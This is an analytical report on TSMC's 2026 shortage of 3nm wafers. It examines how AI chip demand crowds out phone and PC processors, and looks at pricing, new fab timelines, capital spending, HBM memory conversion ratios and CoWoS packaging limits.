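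The Mac shortage fits SemiAnalysis's forecast. Kundojjala and colleagues valued the wafers for Apple's M-series processors at $4.9 billion in 2025, which is about 245,000 wafers at $20,000 each. If TSMC made 1.54 million N3 wafers in 2026 and AI took 60% of them, about 179,000 would be left after AI and phone chips. Macs would have to share those with Intel's PC processors and ordinary server CPUs. Either Apple got fewer wafers for Macs than in 2025, or TSMC made more than 1.54 million wafers, or AI's share was below 60%.

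According to Liu, Apple's constraints were easing by November. Supply-chain sources told Liu that Apple was less confident about sales of its 2026 products than its earnings presentation suggested. A company with weakening sales would rather blame supply than weak demand, so Apple's later statements deserve more caution than its earlier ones. N3 as a whole may also have stayed just as crowded even if Apple's supply eased. In October TSMC told investors it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

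Qualcomm's and MediaTek's sales of phone processors fell early in 2026 because phone companies were ordering fewer, so their results are weak evidence of whether TSMC would have given them more N3 wafers.

### The move to N2

Phone-chip companies wanted better specifications from 2nm, but Liu wrote in July that avoiding the crowded 3nm lines was their bigger goal.

That is hard to reconcile with design times of more than a year. A company selling a 2nm phone processor in autumn 2026 must have begun work by the summer of 2025, when few AI chips used N3. Some companies may have anticipated the crowding, but it seems more likely that the shortage influenced later decisions, such as how many N2 wafers to order and how long to keep selling older chips.

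Apple would almost certainly have moved to N2 anyway. Kundojjala and colleagues found that Apple had taken more than half of each new TSMC node at launch since 20nm, which entered its phones in 2014. They expected Apple's share of N2 to be lower, at 48%, because more AI companies wanted the newest process.

Intel's move away from N3 was also planned. It used N3 for its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors, but its newer Panther Lake uses Intel's own 18A process. Intel's reduced need for N3 wafers would raise AI's share of N3 even if no AI company had asked for more.

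N2 also has limited room for customers leaving N3. If N3 sales stayed at the third quarter's level, other customers would have to move about $4.0 billion of spending a quarter elsewhere for AI's share to rise from 60% to 86%. TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 张's transcript of the October call. Doubling N2's third-quarter revenue would add $3.7 billion, slightly less than those customers would have to move.

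This comparison is crude because Wei compared whole years and N2 sales were still rising steeply. But AMD and other AI companies will also use some of the new N2 capacity, and Liu reported that cloud AI chips were already reducing the 2nm capacity available for phone processors. Phone companies could therefore be short of wafers on both nodes.

### Does TSMC favor AI companies?

Chiam and colleagues wrote that AI customers were getting "clear priority over consumer electronics" in 2026. They cited AI's growth, the AI labs' long-term computing commitments, and the larger dies and more complex packaging that make AI chips more valuable to TSMC. They considered the phone and PC markets saturated.

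Die size is the weakest of these reasons. TSMC sells wafers, and a wafer holding 65 large dies doesn't necessarily cost more than one holding 640 small ones.

Packaging is a better reason for TSMC to favor AI customers. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that the four largest AI chip designers used about $1.20 of CoWoS packaging for every dollar of logic wafers. Apple spent about $24 billion at TSMC that year, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, including roughly $3.5 billion on InFO packaging, or about 17 cents for every dollar it spent on everything else. With packaging included, an AI customer's wafer therefore brings TSMC much more revenue than one of Apple's, although packaging may be less profitable than the wafer itself.

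The argument about long-term commitments is less convincing, because Apple makes them too. It had $56.2 billion of manufacturing purchase obligations in 2025, and Kundojjala and colleagues called Apple TSMC's "predictable baseline" two months before the N3 forecast. The AI labs' commitments are also mostly to cloud companies, which often buy chips from TSMC's customers rather than directly from TSMC.

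In April, Wei ended a passage about expanding N3 by denying that TSMC plays favorites among its customers. He gave nearly the same passage in July and October without the denial. The omission may mean nothing, but by then AI companies were taking more of the node.

When an analyst on TSMC's July call raised the company's growing dependence on a few large customers, Wei said it was not a concern and that the AI industry had many new players. Asked what was driving the increase in investment, he said it was "all AI related, everything."

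TSMC could also be giving wafers to whoever orders first. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explained Nvidia's large allocation mostly this way, and Cook's remark about suppliers is consistent with it. If so, Apple ran short because it ordered too little before the lines filled. AI companies could still end up with most of N3, but only by placing firm orders before phone companies do.

The trade press describes a divide between large and small customers. TechSpot, citing DIGITIMES, reported that TSMC was prioritizing a small group of "loyal" clients while many companies couldn't secure production. Apple is surely one of the loyal clients, since Chen's sources still ranked it with Nvidia as a dominant customer in September. If Apple keeps that position on N3, AI's share can't reach 86% unless Apple chooses to move more chips to N2.

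Chen's sources did describe TSMC changing its allocations. Amazon's extra 3nm capacity followed an increase in its AI tape-outs, which are finished designs sent for manufacture. Chen also linked the changes to MediaTek and Google's TPU. MediaTek sells phone processors and works with Google on TPUs, so it could lose wafers for one and gain them for the other. None of these details identifies a phone company that gave up 3nm wafers to make room for Amazon.

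### What the price rises show

TechNode, citing unnamed industry insiders, reported a 3nm price increase of up to 15% for the second half of 2026. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so outsiders can't confirm the figure.

In July an analyst asked Wei how TSMC sets prices, noting that memory makers had become more profitable. Wei said he was jealous of their margins, but that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive that. A 15% increase is consistent with what he said.

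A 15% price increase is also small for a severe shortage. Phone memory, by comparison, had roughly quadrupled in price over a year. On the same TSMC call, another analyst suggested that customers wanted 30% to 50% more wafers at 3nm and below than TSMC could supply. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big." A 15% increase would probably do little to close the gap, which is why TSMC has to ration wafers.

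The increase matters little to most buyers. At $20,000 a wafer, 15% adds $3,000.

| Product | Chips per wafer | Added cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 550 | $5.50 |
| Basic Mac processor | 307 | $10 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 6.4 | $470 |

The first two counts are the earlier estimates of working dies, and the Rubin count comes from SemiAnalysis's conversion rate. An extra $5.50 is far less than the roughly $95 that memory was adding to the cost of a phone, and it wouldn't persuade a phone company to redesign its processor for N2, where wafers cost more. If phone companies moved to N2 because of the shortage, they were worried about getting enough chips.

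Some of the increase may cover TSMC's costs. Wei said in July that the company was paying inflated prices for equipment. In October, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, he said wafer prices would vary by production site and technology. Fabs outside Taiwan cost more to run.

TSMC's margin forecast is weak evidence that scarcity played a part. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said strong demand for advanced processes would partly offset the cost of ramping up N2. Demand can raise a manufacturer's margin by keeping its factories fuller or by letting it charge more. N3 was already full, so higher prices are the more likely explanation for that node, although TSMC may also have filled idle lines on others.

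### Samsung and Intel

Customers who can't get enough N3 wafers could go to Samsung or Intel. AI's share of TSMC's N3 capacity would fall if an AI company moved a chip, and rise if a phone or PC company did.

| Chip | Foundry | Status in 2026 | N3 wafers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor | Samsung | On sale in some Galaxy S26 phones | Phone wafers that Qualcomm would have needed |
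| Intel's Panther Lake PC processor | Intel | In production | PC wafers |
| Tesla's AI5 and AI6 | Samsung and TSMC | Orders reported by SemiAnalysis | Possibly some AI wafers |
| An Nvidia data-center product | Samsung | Reported by SemiAnalysis without details | Unknown |
| Apple's image sensors | Samsung | Deal reported by SemiAnalysis | None |
| Apple's basic M-series processors | Intel | A possibility, with no known order | Mac wafers |

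Only the first two rows list finished products, and in both cases the products reduce demand for N3 from phones and PCs. Of the rest, Tesla's order is the best supported. In July 2025, after Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said publicly that Samsung would make AI6. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC will also make both Tesla chips. TSMC said on its April call that Tesla and Intel both remained customers, according to the summary in AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*.

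Apple's possible move to Intel has attracted the most attention, but it would free few wafers. Kundojjala and colleagues calculated that making 20% of the basic M-series processors at Intel would take 35,000 wafers and bring Intel $630 million, at $18,000 a wafer. They expected at least 70% of these dies to work at Intel, compared with more than 80% at TSMC. At those minimum yields, the same chips would need about 31,000 N3 wafers, less than a week of TSMC's output. They thought the basic M-series was a sensible place for Apple to start, and listed simpler parts, such as Wi-Fi chips and display drivers, as possibilities with less impact.

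Moving all of Apple's main processors would be much harder. Kundojjala and colleagues estimated that Apple would have to spend $2 billion to $5 billion on redesign and testing, and might sell inferior products for two or three years while the new foundry improved its yields. They put Samsung's 3nm yields at 30% to 40% in the early 2020s, when Apple was becoming more dependent on TSMC. At such yields, a buyer needs at least twice as many wafers for the same number of chips.

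Wei, whose company would lose business if customers switched foundries, has made a similar argument. In July he said that designing for a new process and preparing the capacity takes about five years. If he is right, a company that turned to Samsung or Intel because of the 2026 shortage wouldn't get large volumes until after the period SemiAnalysis's forecast covers. Companies that had already started work with another foundry could move sooner.

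In *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, Chen (2026) reported in July that the shortage was already sending business to other foundries and packaging companies. But demand that moves to a rival's older processes doesn't change who uses N3.

TSMC was also trying to keep its customers from leaving. In October Wei said the company did not intend to leave business to others and was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory. He insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such plant. Supply-chain sources in Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026) thought his remarks showed TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly.

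## Construction plans: how fast TSMC can add 3nm capacity

SemiAnalysis forecast in March 2026 that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for N3 wafers for two years, until about March 2028. TSMC's construction schedule supports that forecast. The company plans four more N3 fabs, but under that schedule only two are certain to have started production by then, and neither is likely to be at full output. Any large increase in N3 capacity in 2027 has to come from lines that TSMC already runs.

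### From building to full output

Chiam and colleagues blamed the shortage on a lack of cleanroom space, and The Decoder concluded that billions in extra spending wouldn't fix it quickly. A cleanroom needs filtered air, a floor that barely vibrates, and supplies of very pure water and gases. TSMC has to build all of this before it can install the chipmaking machines.

Patel estimates that one EUV machine can handle 2,500 N3 wafers a month, so a fab making 30,000 a month would need 12 EUV machines, plus many more machines for etching, deposition and inspection. Once these are installed, engineers adjust the new line until its wafers match those from existing fabs, a step called qualification, and customers test the chips before accepting them. Output rises over the following months as TSMC adds machines and fixes the causes of defects. Wei estimates that all of this takes two to three years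 for construction and another one or two for the ramp in output.

TSMC's second Arizona fab shows how long the later stages can take. Wei said on TSMC's April call that construction was already complete. In October, according to 张's transcript, TSMC was still moving in and installing equipment, and it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That is at least about 15 months after the building was finished, so cleanroom space isn't TSMC's only constraint.

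In July TSMC told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans purchases with toolmakers well in advance. An analyst on the call noted that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028, which is too late to help N3 output in 2027. By October TSMC was describing equipment supply as tight.

### The four new fabs

The dates below come from 张's transcript of the October call, and the earlier plans come from TSMC's April call. Focus Taiwan reported the first change to the Arizona date in January 2026.

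| N3 fab | Planned start of volume production | How the plan changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, new fab announced in April | First half of 2027 | No change |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 | Moved from 2028 to the second half of 2027, then to the third quarter |
| Tainan, further fab announced in October | First half of 2028 | New |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | TSMC chose 3nm for it by April |

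The Tainan dates look surprisingly early for fabs that take two to three years to build. TSMC announced one at most 14 months before production and the other 15 to 20 months before. It had probably started work on the sites before the announcements, perhaps with another node in mind. Switching a project to N3 partway through is faster than starting on empty land, but TSMC can do this only where it has a suitable building. TSMC also needs sites in Taiwan for N2. Wei said in April that the company gives its newest node priority there because production has to stay close to the engineers developing the process.

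TSMC hasn't disclosed how many wafers the new fabs will make. Evertiq notes that neither the company nor the city of Tainan has given the size of the fab announced in October. A rough calculation still shows that the first Tainan fab can add little in 2027, assuming that output rises evenly to its full level and each wafer takes four months to make.

| Month production starts | Wafers finished in 2027, if output reaches 30,000 a month after 18 months | Wafers finished in 2027, if output reaches 60,000 a month after 12 months |
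|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| April 2027 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| June 2027 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

TSMC's existing lines can make about 2 million N3 wafers a year at the capacity TechNode reported for the second quarter. With an April start, the new fab would add between 1% and 4% to that total. Even a very large fab that opened in January and ramped quickly would add 9%. If the smaller fab's numbers applied to Arizona, it would finish at most 5,000 wafers before the end of the year.

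Wei told investors the same thing in January 2026, in remarks that the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. He said the year's spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027. He expected capacity to rise significantly in 2028 and 2029, and hoped the gap between supply and demand would be narrow by then.

### Getting more from existing lines

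Wei said in January that TSMC was relying on productivity for 2026 and 2027. A fab can finish more wafers if its machines break down less often or spend less time waiting for work. An extra 1% from the existing N3 lines is about 20,000 wafers a year, nearly as many as the new Tainan fab would add if it started in April and followed the slower ramp.

Converting N5 tools can add more N3 capacity, but N3E needs more EUV layers than N5. If EUV machines are the limit, TSMC gives up about 136 N5 wafers for every 100 N3E wafers it gains. To raise N3 capacity by 10%, or about 17,000 wafers a month, it would have to give up about 23,000 N5 wafers a month. A line makes no wafers during conversion, which takes 6 to 12 months according to Wccftech, so conversions that begin after mid-2027 will add little to that year's output.

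N5 capacity was also in use in 2026. Although N5's share of wafer revenue fell, its sales rose from roughly $12.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $13.1 billion a year later. Converting N5 lines to N3 should get easier as Nvidia replaces Blackwell with Rubin and needs fewer N5 wafers. If that changeover is slow, TSMC will have to choose between making this year's AI chips on N5 and next year's on N3.

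TSMC can also run some N3 process steps in its N7 and N5 fabs. Its original 7nm process used no EUV light, so the N7 fabs are mainly useful for N3's less demanding layers. They can do little to raise N3 output once the EUV machines in the N3 fabs are the bottleneck.

TSMC also plans to free up a smaller amount of space by winding down two old fabs, which use 6-inch and 8-inch wafers. Wei said in April that the space would support leading-edge products, but he didn't say whether that meant making wafers or packaging chips.

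Because conversions move capacity from N5 to N3, the combined growth of the two nodes measures expansion better than N3's growth alone. An analyst on the July call recalled a TSMC chart that showed combined capacity growing 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and the 2nm family growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei replied, "now is bigger," but gave no new figures.

### Will the shortage last two years?

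If N3 capacity grew by 25% in 2027 and N2 capacity doubled, combined capacity at the two nodes would grow by about 40%, weighted by each node's third-quarter revenue. TSMC could then close much or all of the 30% to 50% gap an analyst suggested in July, provided demand stopped growing.

TSMC expects demand to keep growing. In January it forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percent a year through 2029. By July Wei said growth was stronger than that, but he couldn't give a figure because it kept increasing. TSMC can't expand quickly because of construction times, but the two-year shortage also depends on AI companies continuing to raise their orders.

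Wei's statements mostly agree with SemiAnalysis. Shortly before N2 production began in late 2025, he said that advanced-node capacity fell short of AI demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand*. In January 2026 he said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck, ahead of electricity. In April he expected supply to remain very tight. When an analyst asked in July whether it would still be short at the end of 2027, Wei wouldn't guarantee it. He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but said it might dip along the way.

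TSMC has reasons both to exaggerate the shortage and to play it down. A shortage helps TSMC raise prices, but it also encourages customers to look at Samsung and Intel, as analysts kept pointing out to Wei. TSMC's spending is better evidence of demand than its statements, since the company will lose money on the new fabs if the demand doesn't last.

### Capital spending in 2026

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what TSMC spends on buildings and equipment. The company raised its 2026 budget over the year.

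| Earnings call | 2026 capex budget | TSMC's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| January | $52 billion to $56 billion | Investment for demand in later years |
| April | Toward the high end of that range | Strong AI demand and earlier equipment deliveries |
| July | $60 billion to $64 billion | Higher demand, then higher tool prices |
| October | $60 billion to $64 billion | Continued strong demand |

The midpoint rose by $8 billion, or 15%, but Wei's comment about inflation means TSMC's equipment purchases grew by less than that. In October, TSMC left the budget unchanged even though it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

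TSMC may also have trouble spending the money in time. It spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third, or $40.6 billion in total. To reach even the bottom of its range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 24% more than in the second. Payments are often due when machines arrive, so a shortfall in spending could mean late deliveries.

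The budget can't be converted into a number of N3 wafers. TSMC planned to spend 70% to 80% of it, or roughly $42 billion to $51 billion, on advanced processes, but that includes N2 and preparations for A14, the node after N2. The extra $100 billion that TSMC pledged to Arizona in July is for packaging and processes at 2nm and below. Very little of the money TSMC spends in 2027 could produce N3 wafers before 2028. 张 reports that analysts' average forecast for that year's capex was $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

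### Was TSMC "caught flat-footed"?

Chiam and colleagues wrote that TSMC had been "caught flat-footed" by AI demand. They say the largest computing buildout in history began in late 2022, but TSMC's capex didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Stratechery reports that capex fell in both 2023 and 2024, then rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025. TSMC's finance chief put the three-year total at $101 billion, so capex averaged about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024.

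Total capex only indirectly measures what TSMC did about N3. TSMC's long-standing practice of not adding capacity to a node that has reached its target may matter more. The practice makes sense when customers move to the next node and free up capacity for others. But in 2026, AI companies started using N3 while phone and PC companies were still using it. In April, Wei announced that TSMC would depart from the practice, citing AI demand.

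TSMC's rapid revisions suggest that it underestimated demand. In April it expected 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30%. It raised that forecast to slightly above 40% in July and about 44% in October. Over the same months it raised its capex budget and added a fourth N3 fab to a plan for three.

SemiAnalysis has the benefit of hindsight, though. Most AI accelerators stayed on N5 through 2025, and according to Epoch AI, wafers weren't the main limit on their production that year. If TSMC had opened another N3 fab in 2025, AI companies would have had little use for it until Rubin production began. The extra capacity would have been very valuable in 2026, but TSMC would have had to commit to the fab around 2023, long before customers placed most of their orders for 2026.

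Thompson accepts that TSMC has been rational, but he objects that cloud companies bear the cost of its caution. If TSMC builds too much, it pays for empty factories, but if it builds too little, cloud companies lose the revenue they could have earned with more chips. He calls TSMC a brake on the AI buildout and argues that customers can't change this by asking for more wafers, because they would be asking TSMC to take a risk it has already declined. He thinks TSMC will take that risk only if it fears losing business to Samsung or Intel.

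Empty fabs are expensive. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC had budgeted $65 billion for three Arizona fabs, or about $22 billion each. If TSMC depreciates a $20 billion fab evenly over five years, it records a cost of $4 billion a year whether or not the machines are running. (Buildings last longer than that, so this is somewhat too high.) A fab that can make 30,000 wafers a month and sells them for $20,000 each would bring in $7.2 billion a year when full. When half full, it would bring in $3.6 billion, which wouldn't cover the depreciation, let alone wages, materials and electricity.

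TSMC also risks AI companies leaving N3. Its newest N3 fabs won't start production until 2028, so on a five-year schedule it will be depreciating their equipment until about 2033. AMD is already moving its main accelerator dies to N2, and other companies may follow. TSMC could fill the fabs with cheaper products or convert them again, but it would probably earn less than it hoped. But its finance chief said in April that margins are generally very high once a node's equipment is fully depreciated, so N3 would be very profitable if demand for it lasted.

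Wei has publicly defended this caution. In January he said that he was "very nervous" about the spending and that investing carelessly would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. In July he called TSMC's capacity planning "disciplined". By October, according to 张's transcript, the company had sent teams to inspect data-center construction and power supplies in the United States. Wei said the results of the inspections were good, though TSMC has an interest in reassuring its investors.

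TSMC can use these checks to find out whether a customer will install its next batch of chips, but not whether that customer will still want N3 wafers in 2030, which is the harder question for a company building fabs.

TSMC's later spending plans make Thompson's description of a brake less convincing. When he wrote in January, TSMC planned to increase spending by 32% in 2026. Its July budget is 46% to 56% above 2025 spending, so capex is set to grow faster than sales, even though the finance chief said in April that he expected sales to grow faster than capex over the next several years. Higher tool prices account for some of that difference.

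It's unclear whether competition caused the change, as Thompson would predict. Wei said in April that TSMC based its capacity plans on customer demand, not on competitors, but in July he said that "every time when we think about business, we consider the competition." TSMC had not lost a major N3 customer in the meantime, so demand seems the more likely explanation. In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, Liu also treats the October decision as a sign that TSMC is confident AI demand will last for years.

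### How new capacity could change AI's 2027 share

More N3 wafers wouldn't necessarily mean a larger AI share. Suppose TSMC makes 2 million N3 wafers in 2027 and AI companies get 86%, leaving 280,000 for everyone else. If productivity and conversions put output 100,000 wafers above or below plan, the effect on that split depends on which customers gain or lose wafers.

| Change in N3 output | Who gains or loses the wafers | AI share |
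|---|---|---|
| None | No one | 86% |
| 100,000 more | AI companies | 87% |
| 100,000 more | Phone and PC companies | 82% |
| 100,000 fewer | AI companies | 85% |
| 100,000 fewer | Phone and PC companies | 91% |

AI companies already have most of the wafers, so gaining or losing some barely changes their share. AI's share changes much more when phone and PC companies gain or lose wafers. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 86% could therefore be too high if the expansion succeeds and TSMC uses it to relieve Apple's shortage, or too low if the expansion falls short and TSMC protects its AI customers.

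Wei cited AI demand as the reason for the N3 expansion, so AI companies will probably get most of any extra wafers. But TSMC moved up its Arizona schedule because its American customers urged it to, and those customers include Apple as well as Nvidia.

N2 construction could matter more than any of the new N3 fabs. Phone companies can leave N3 in large numbers only if TSMC expands N2 on schedule. A delay would keep some of their processors on N3 through 2027, and TSMC would then have to take wafers from those customers to reach an AI share of 86%.

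## Memory and packaging estimates: can a freed wafer become an AI chip?

An extra N3 wafer becomes an accelerator only if the buyer also has HBM and packaging for it. By late 2026 HBM was probably limiting Nvidia's Rubin shipments more than N3 wafers were. Chiam and colleagues had warned in March that memory would be the next big constraint after N3. They also expected the packaging shortage to ease, but that prediction was less accurate.

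A company can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcest part allows. Suppose Nvidia has compute dies for 100 GPUs, packaging for 90 and HBM for 80. It can ship 80, and another N3 wafer would only add to the dies in storage.

Nvidia also has to order the wafers before it knows whether the other parts will arrive. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens roughly two months after the foundry makes the logic dies. A memory shortage therefore delays deliveries first and reduces wafer orders later, if at all.

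### Why HBM takes so many wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimated that a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM. They expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the version Rubin uses, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027. S&P Global (2026) reports that the memory maker Micron also puts the ratio above three and says it rises with each generation. Micron knows its own production lines, so its estimate is good support for SemiAnalysis's figure.

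HBM dies are larger for the same amount of memory, partly because they need vertical connections through the silicon to reach the other dies in the stack. *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung expects dies to get larger again in HBM4E and HBM5, and to need many more layers of metal wiring.

Stacking wastes some good dies too. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after assembly, about 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks work. Speed requirements reduce the supply further. Nvidia wanted each HBM4 data pin to carry about 11 gigabits per second, and Chiam and colleagues reported that memory makers were struggling to reach that speed with acceptable yields.

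SemiAnalysis's percentages imply that HBM made up about 9% of the DRAM bits customers wanted in 2026. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, supplying that 9% would take about 22% of all DRAM wafers. If it needs four times as much, the share would be about 28%.

Each new accelerator also needs more HBM than the one before it. According to Chiam and colleagues, Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. AMD's MI400 has 50% more than the MI350, while Amazon and Google are moving from 8-layer stacks to 12-layer ones. HBM demand would therefore grow quickly even if TSMC made the same number of accelerators every year.

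### How much HBM could a consumer slump free?

Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% cut in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free about 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM, which they described as nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand.

That comparison makes the relief look about three times larger than it is, because it compares bits of ordinary DRAM directly with bits of HBM. A memory maker can shift production to HBM only by starting HBM wafers in place of ordinary DRAM wafers, and each HBM wafer yields far fewer bits. The last two columns below apply the two conversion ratios to SemiAnalysis's scenarios.

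| Cut in consumer shipments | Ordinary DRAM freed (million gigabits) | HBM from the same wafers at 3:1 | HBM from the same wafers at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 3,692 (11% of 2026 HBM demand) | 2,769 (8%) |
| 25% | 27,690 | 9,230 (27%) | 6,923 (20%) |
| 50% | 55,390 | 18,463 (53%) | 13,848 (40%) |

Rubin uses HBM4, so the four-to-one column is the better guide for Nvidia. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, or 2,304 gigabits, so even the smallest amount in that column, 2,769 million gigabits, would supply about 1.2 million GPUs. SemiAnalysis's more extreme phone-wafer scenario would produce logic for only 0.7 million GPUs.

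But memory makers had probably planned for some of this decline already. SemiAnalysis's main forecast was that consumer shipments would fall 10% to 15%, and it believed Samsung's production plans assumed a fall of that size. Phone sales in 2026 fell by about that much or somewhat more, so the decline may have freed little DRAM that memory makers hadn't already assigned to other customers.

AI companies can also use ordinary DRAM without conversion. Each Vera CPU comes with 1,536 GB of it, three times as much as Nvidia's previous CPU. The 36 Veras in a Rubin rack have about 55,300 GB of ordinary DRAM, while the 72 GPUs have about 20,700 GB of HBM. If HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the CPUs' memory takes about two-thirds as much capacity as the GPUs' does. Chiam and colleagues expected server demand to more than offset weak consumer sales over the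 next two years.

### Why memory makers had little reason to switch

In October 2025, memory makers were still prioritizing HBM. The South Korean company SK hynix said the industry's focus on HBM was limiting the supply of general-purpose memory, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). HBM had earned higher margins than general-purpose memory, so SK hynix gained by moving wafers to it.

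Memory makers agreed on HBM prices for 2026 before ordinary DRAM became much more expensive. Micron said in December 2025 that it had settled price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply. By March, Chiam and colleagues found, margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on contracted HBM.

HBM's higher price per gigabyte wasn't enough to make up for the four-to-one conversion ratio. At that ratio, a gigabyte of HBM has to sell for four times as much as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Phone DRAM was selling for around $10 per gigabyte, so HBM4 would have needed to sell for about $40, plus enough to cover the extra cost of stacking and testing.

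Chiam and colleagues predicted that AI companies would have to pay more for their 2027 supply, and they seem to have been right. According to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*, SK hynix said in October 2026 that it had agreed on 2027 prices that reflected HBM4's higher value. The company expected the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow considerably, but it didn't say the gap would close. The new prices give SK hynix less reason to avoid HBM, but they may not be enough to make it move many more wafers there.

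Long-term contracts make switching even harder. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix has promised more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under such contracts. Samsung has signed contracts with ten large customers and was extending them beyond data-center companies to phone, car and networking companies. Any capacity reserved for these customers' ordinary DRAM is no longer available for conversion.

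### Was CoWoS "tight but easing"?

Chiam and colleagues had some basis for this description of TSMC's packaging in March. According to Epoch AI's sources, CoWoS capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. (These figures count wafers of finished packages, not N3 wafers.) SemiAnalysis also argued that TSMC would plan CoWoS around its N3 output, since packaging lines are useless without dies to package.

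C. C. Wei gave a very different account on TSMC's July earnings call. Asked by an analyst about competition from Intel's packaging, he said that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." Wei had an obvious reason to sound relaxed about a competitor, but he also volunteered that he hoped Intel would succeed, because more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell wafers. That makes sense only if packaging was limiting some wafer sales, or soon would be.

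This is hard to reconcile with N3 lines that were already full. If TSMC was selling every N3 wafer it could make, more packaging in July wouldn't have increased its N3 wafer sales that month. Wei may have been thinking of other nodes, or of the larger number of N3 wafers TSMC expected to make later. Either way, his remarks are evidence against the claim that packaging had stopped being a serious constraint.

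Trade reports agree with him. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) covers the same earnings call, so it isn't independent evidence. But nine days before the call, Chen had reported that Nvidia and other AI chip companies were short of both advanced wafers and CoWoS. In September, Chen reported that CoWoS was still scarce.

CoWoS capacity may well have kept growing through 2026 while demand grew faster, in which case SemiAnalysis correctly forecast TSMC's expansion but was wrong about the shortage.

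Larger packages would make this more likely. According to 张's transcript, Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and developing versions 9 and 14 times the limit. A square package of five reticles covers about 4,290 mm², and at most 12 fit on a 300 mm wafer. If a Rubin needs a package that large, the 0.7 million extra GPUs in SemiAnalysis's phone scenario would take about 58,000 CoWoS wafers, almost a month of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025.

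Chips have to be tested after packaging, and Wei said in July that testing machines were also in short supply because some customers' products needed more testing. TSMC sets aside 10% to 20% of its capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026, for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. It doesn't publish a separate packaging budget because it moves money to whichever step is the bottleneck.

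### Packaging outside TSMC

AI companies have three main alternatives to TSMC's own packaging lines. Taiwan's ASE, which owns SPIL, and the American company Amkor package and test chips that others have made. Intel offers a competing packaging design called EMIB.

| Option | How it adds capacity | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| ASE/SPIL | Does CoWoS work for TSMC's customers | Past outsourcing, according to Chiam and colleagues |
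| Amkor | Does CoWoS work for TSMC's customers | Nvidia's H200 accelerators for China |
| Intel's EMIB | Replaces CoWoS with Intel's own method | Some Trainium and TPU chips |

Outsourcing CoWoS is the easier change for a customer because the package can stay much the same. Nvidia turned to Amkor when it expected permission to export H200s to China. But the H200 is an older product, and Rubin's larger package is harder to make. Wei said in October that he knew of no other company mass-producing five-reticle packages.

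In the same month, 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026) reported that TSMC was bringing in another CoWoS partner, apparently the American foundry GlobalFoundries. TSMC would have little need for more partners if it had enough packaging capacity of its own.

EMIB requires a different package design from CoWoS. The most common forms of CoWoS place all the dies and HBM on one large intermediate layer, called an interposer. EMIB instead uses small pieces of silicon, called bridges, which sit inside the package's base and connect neighboring dies only where they meet, so Intel doesn't have to make a large interposer for every chip. A newer version, EMIB-T, also passes power up through the bridges, which helps with HBM4.

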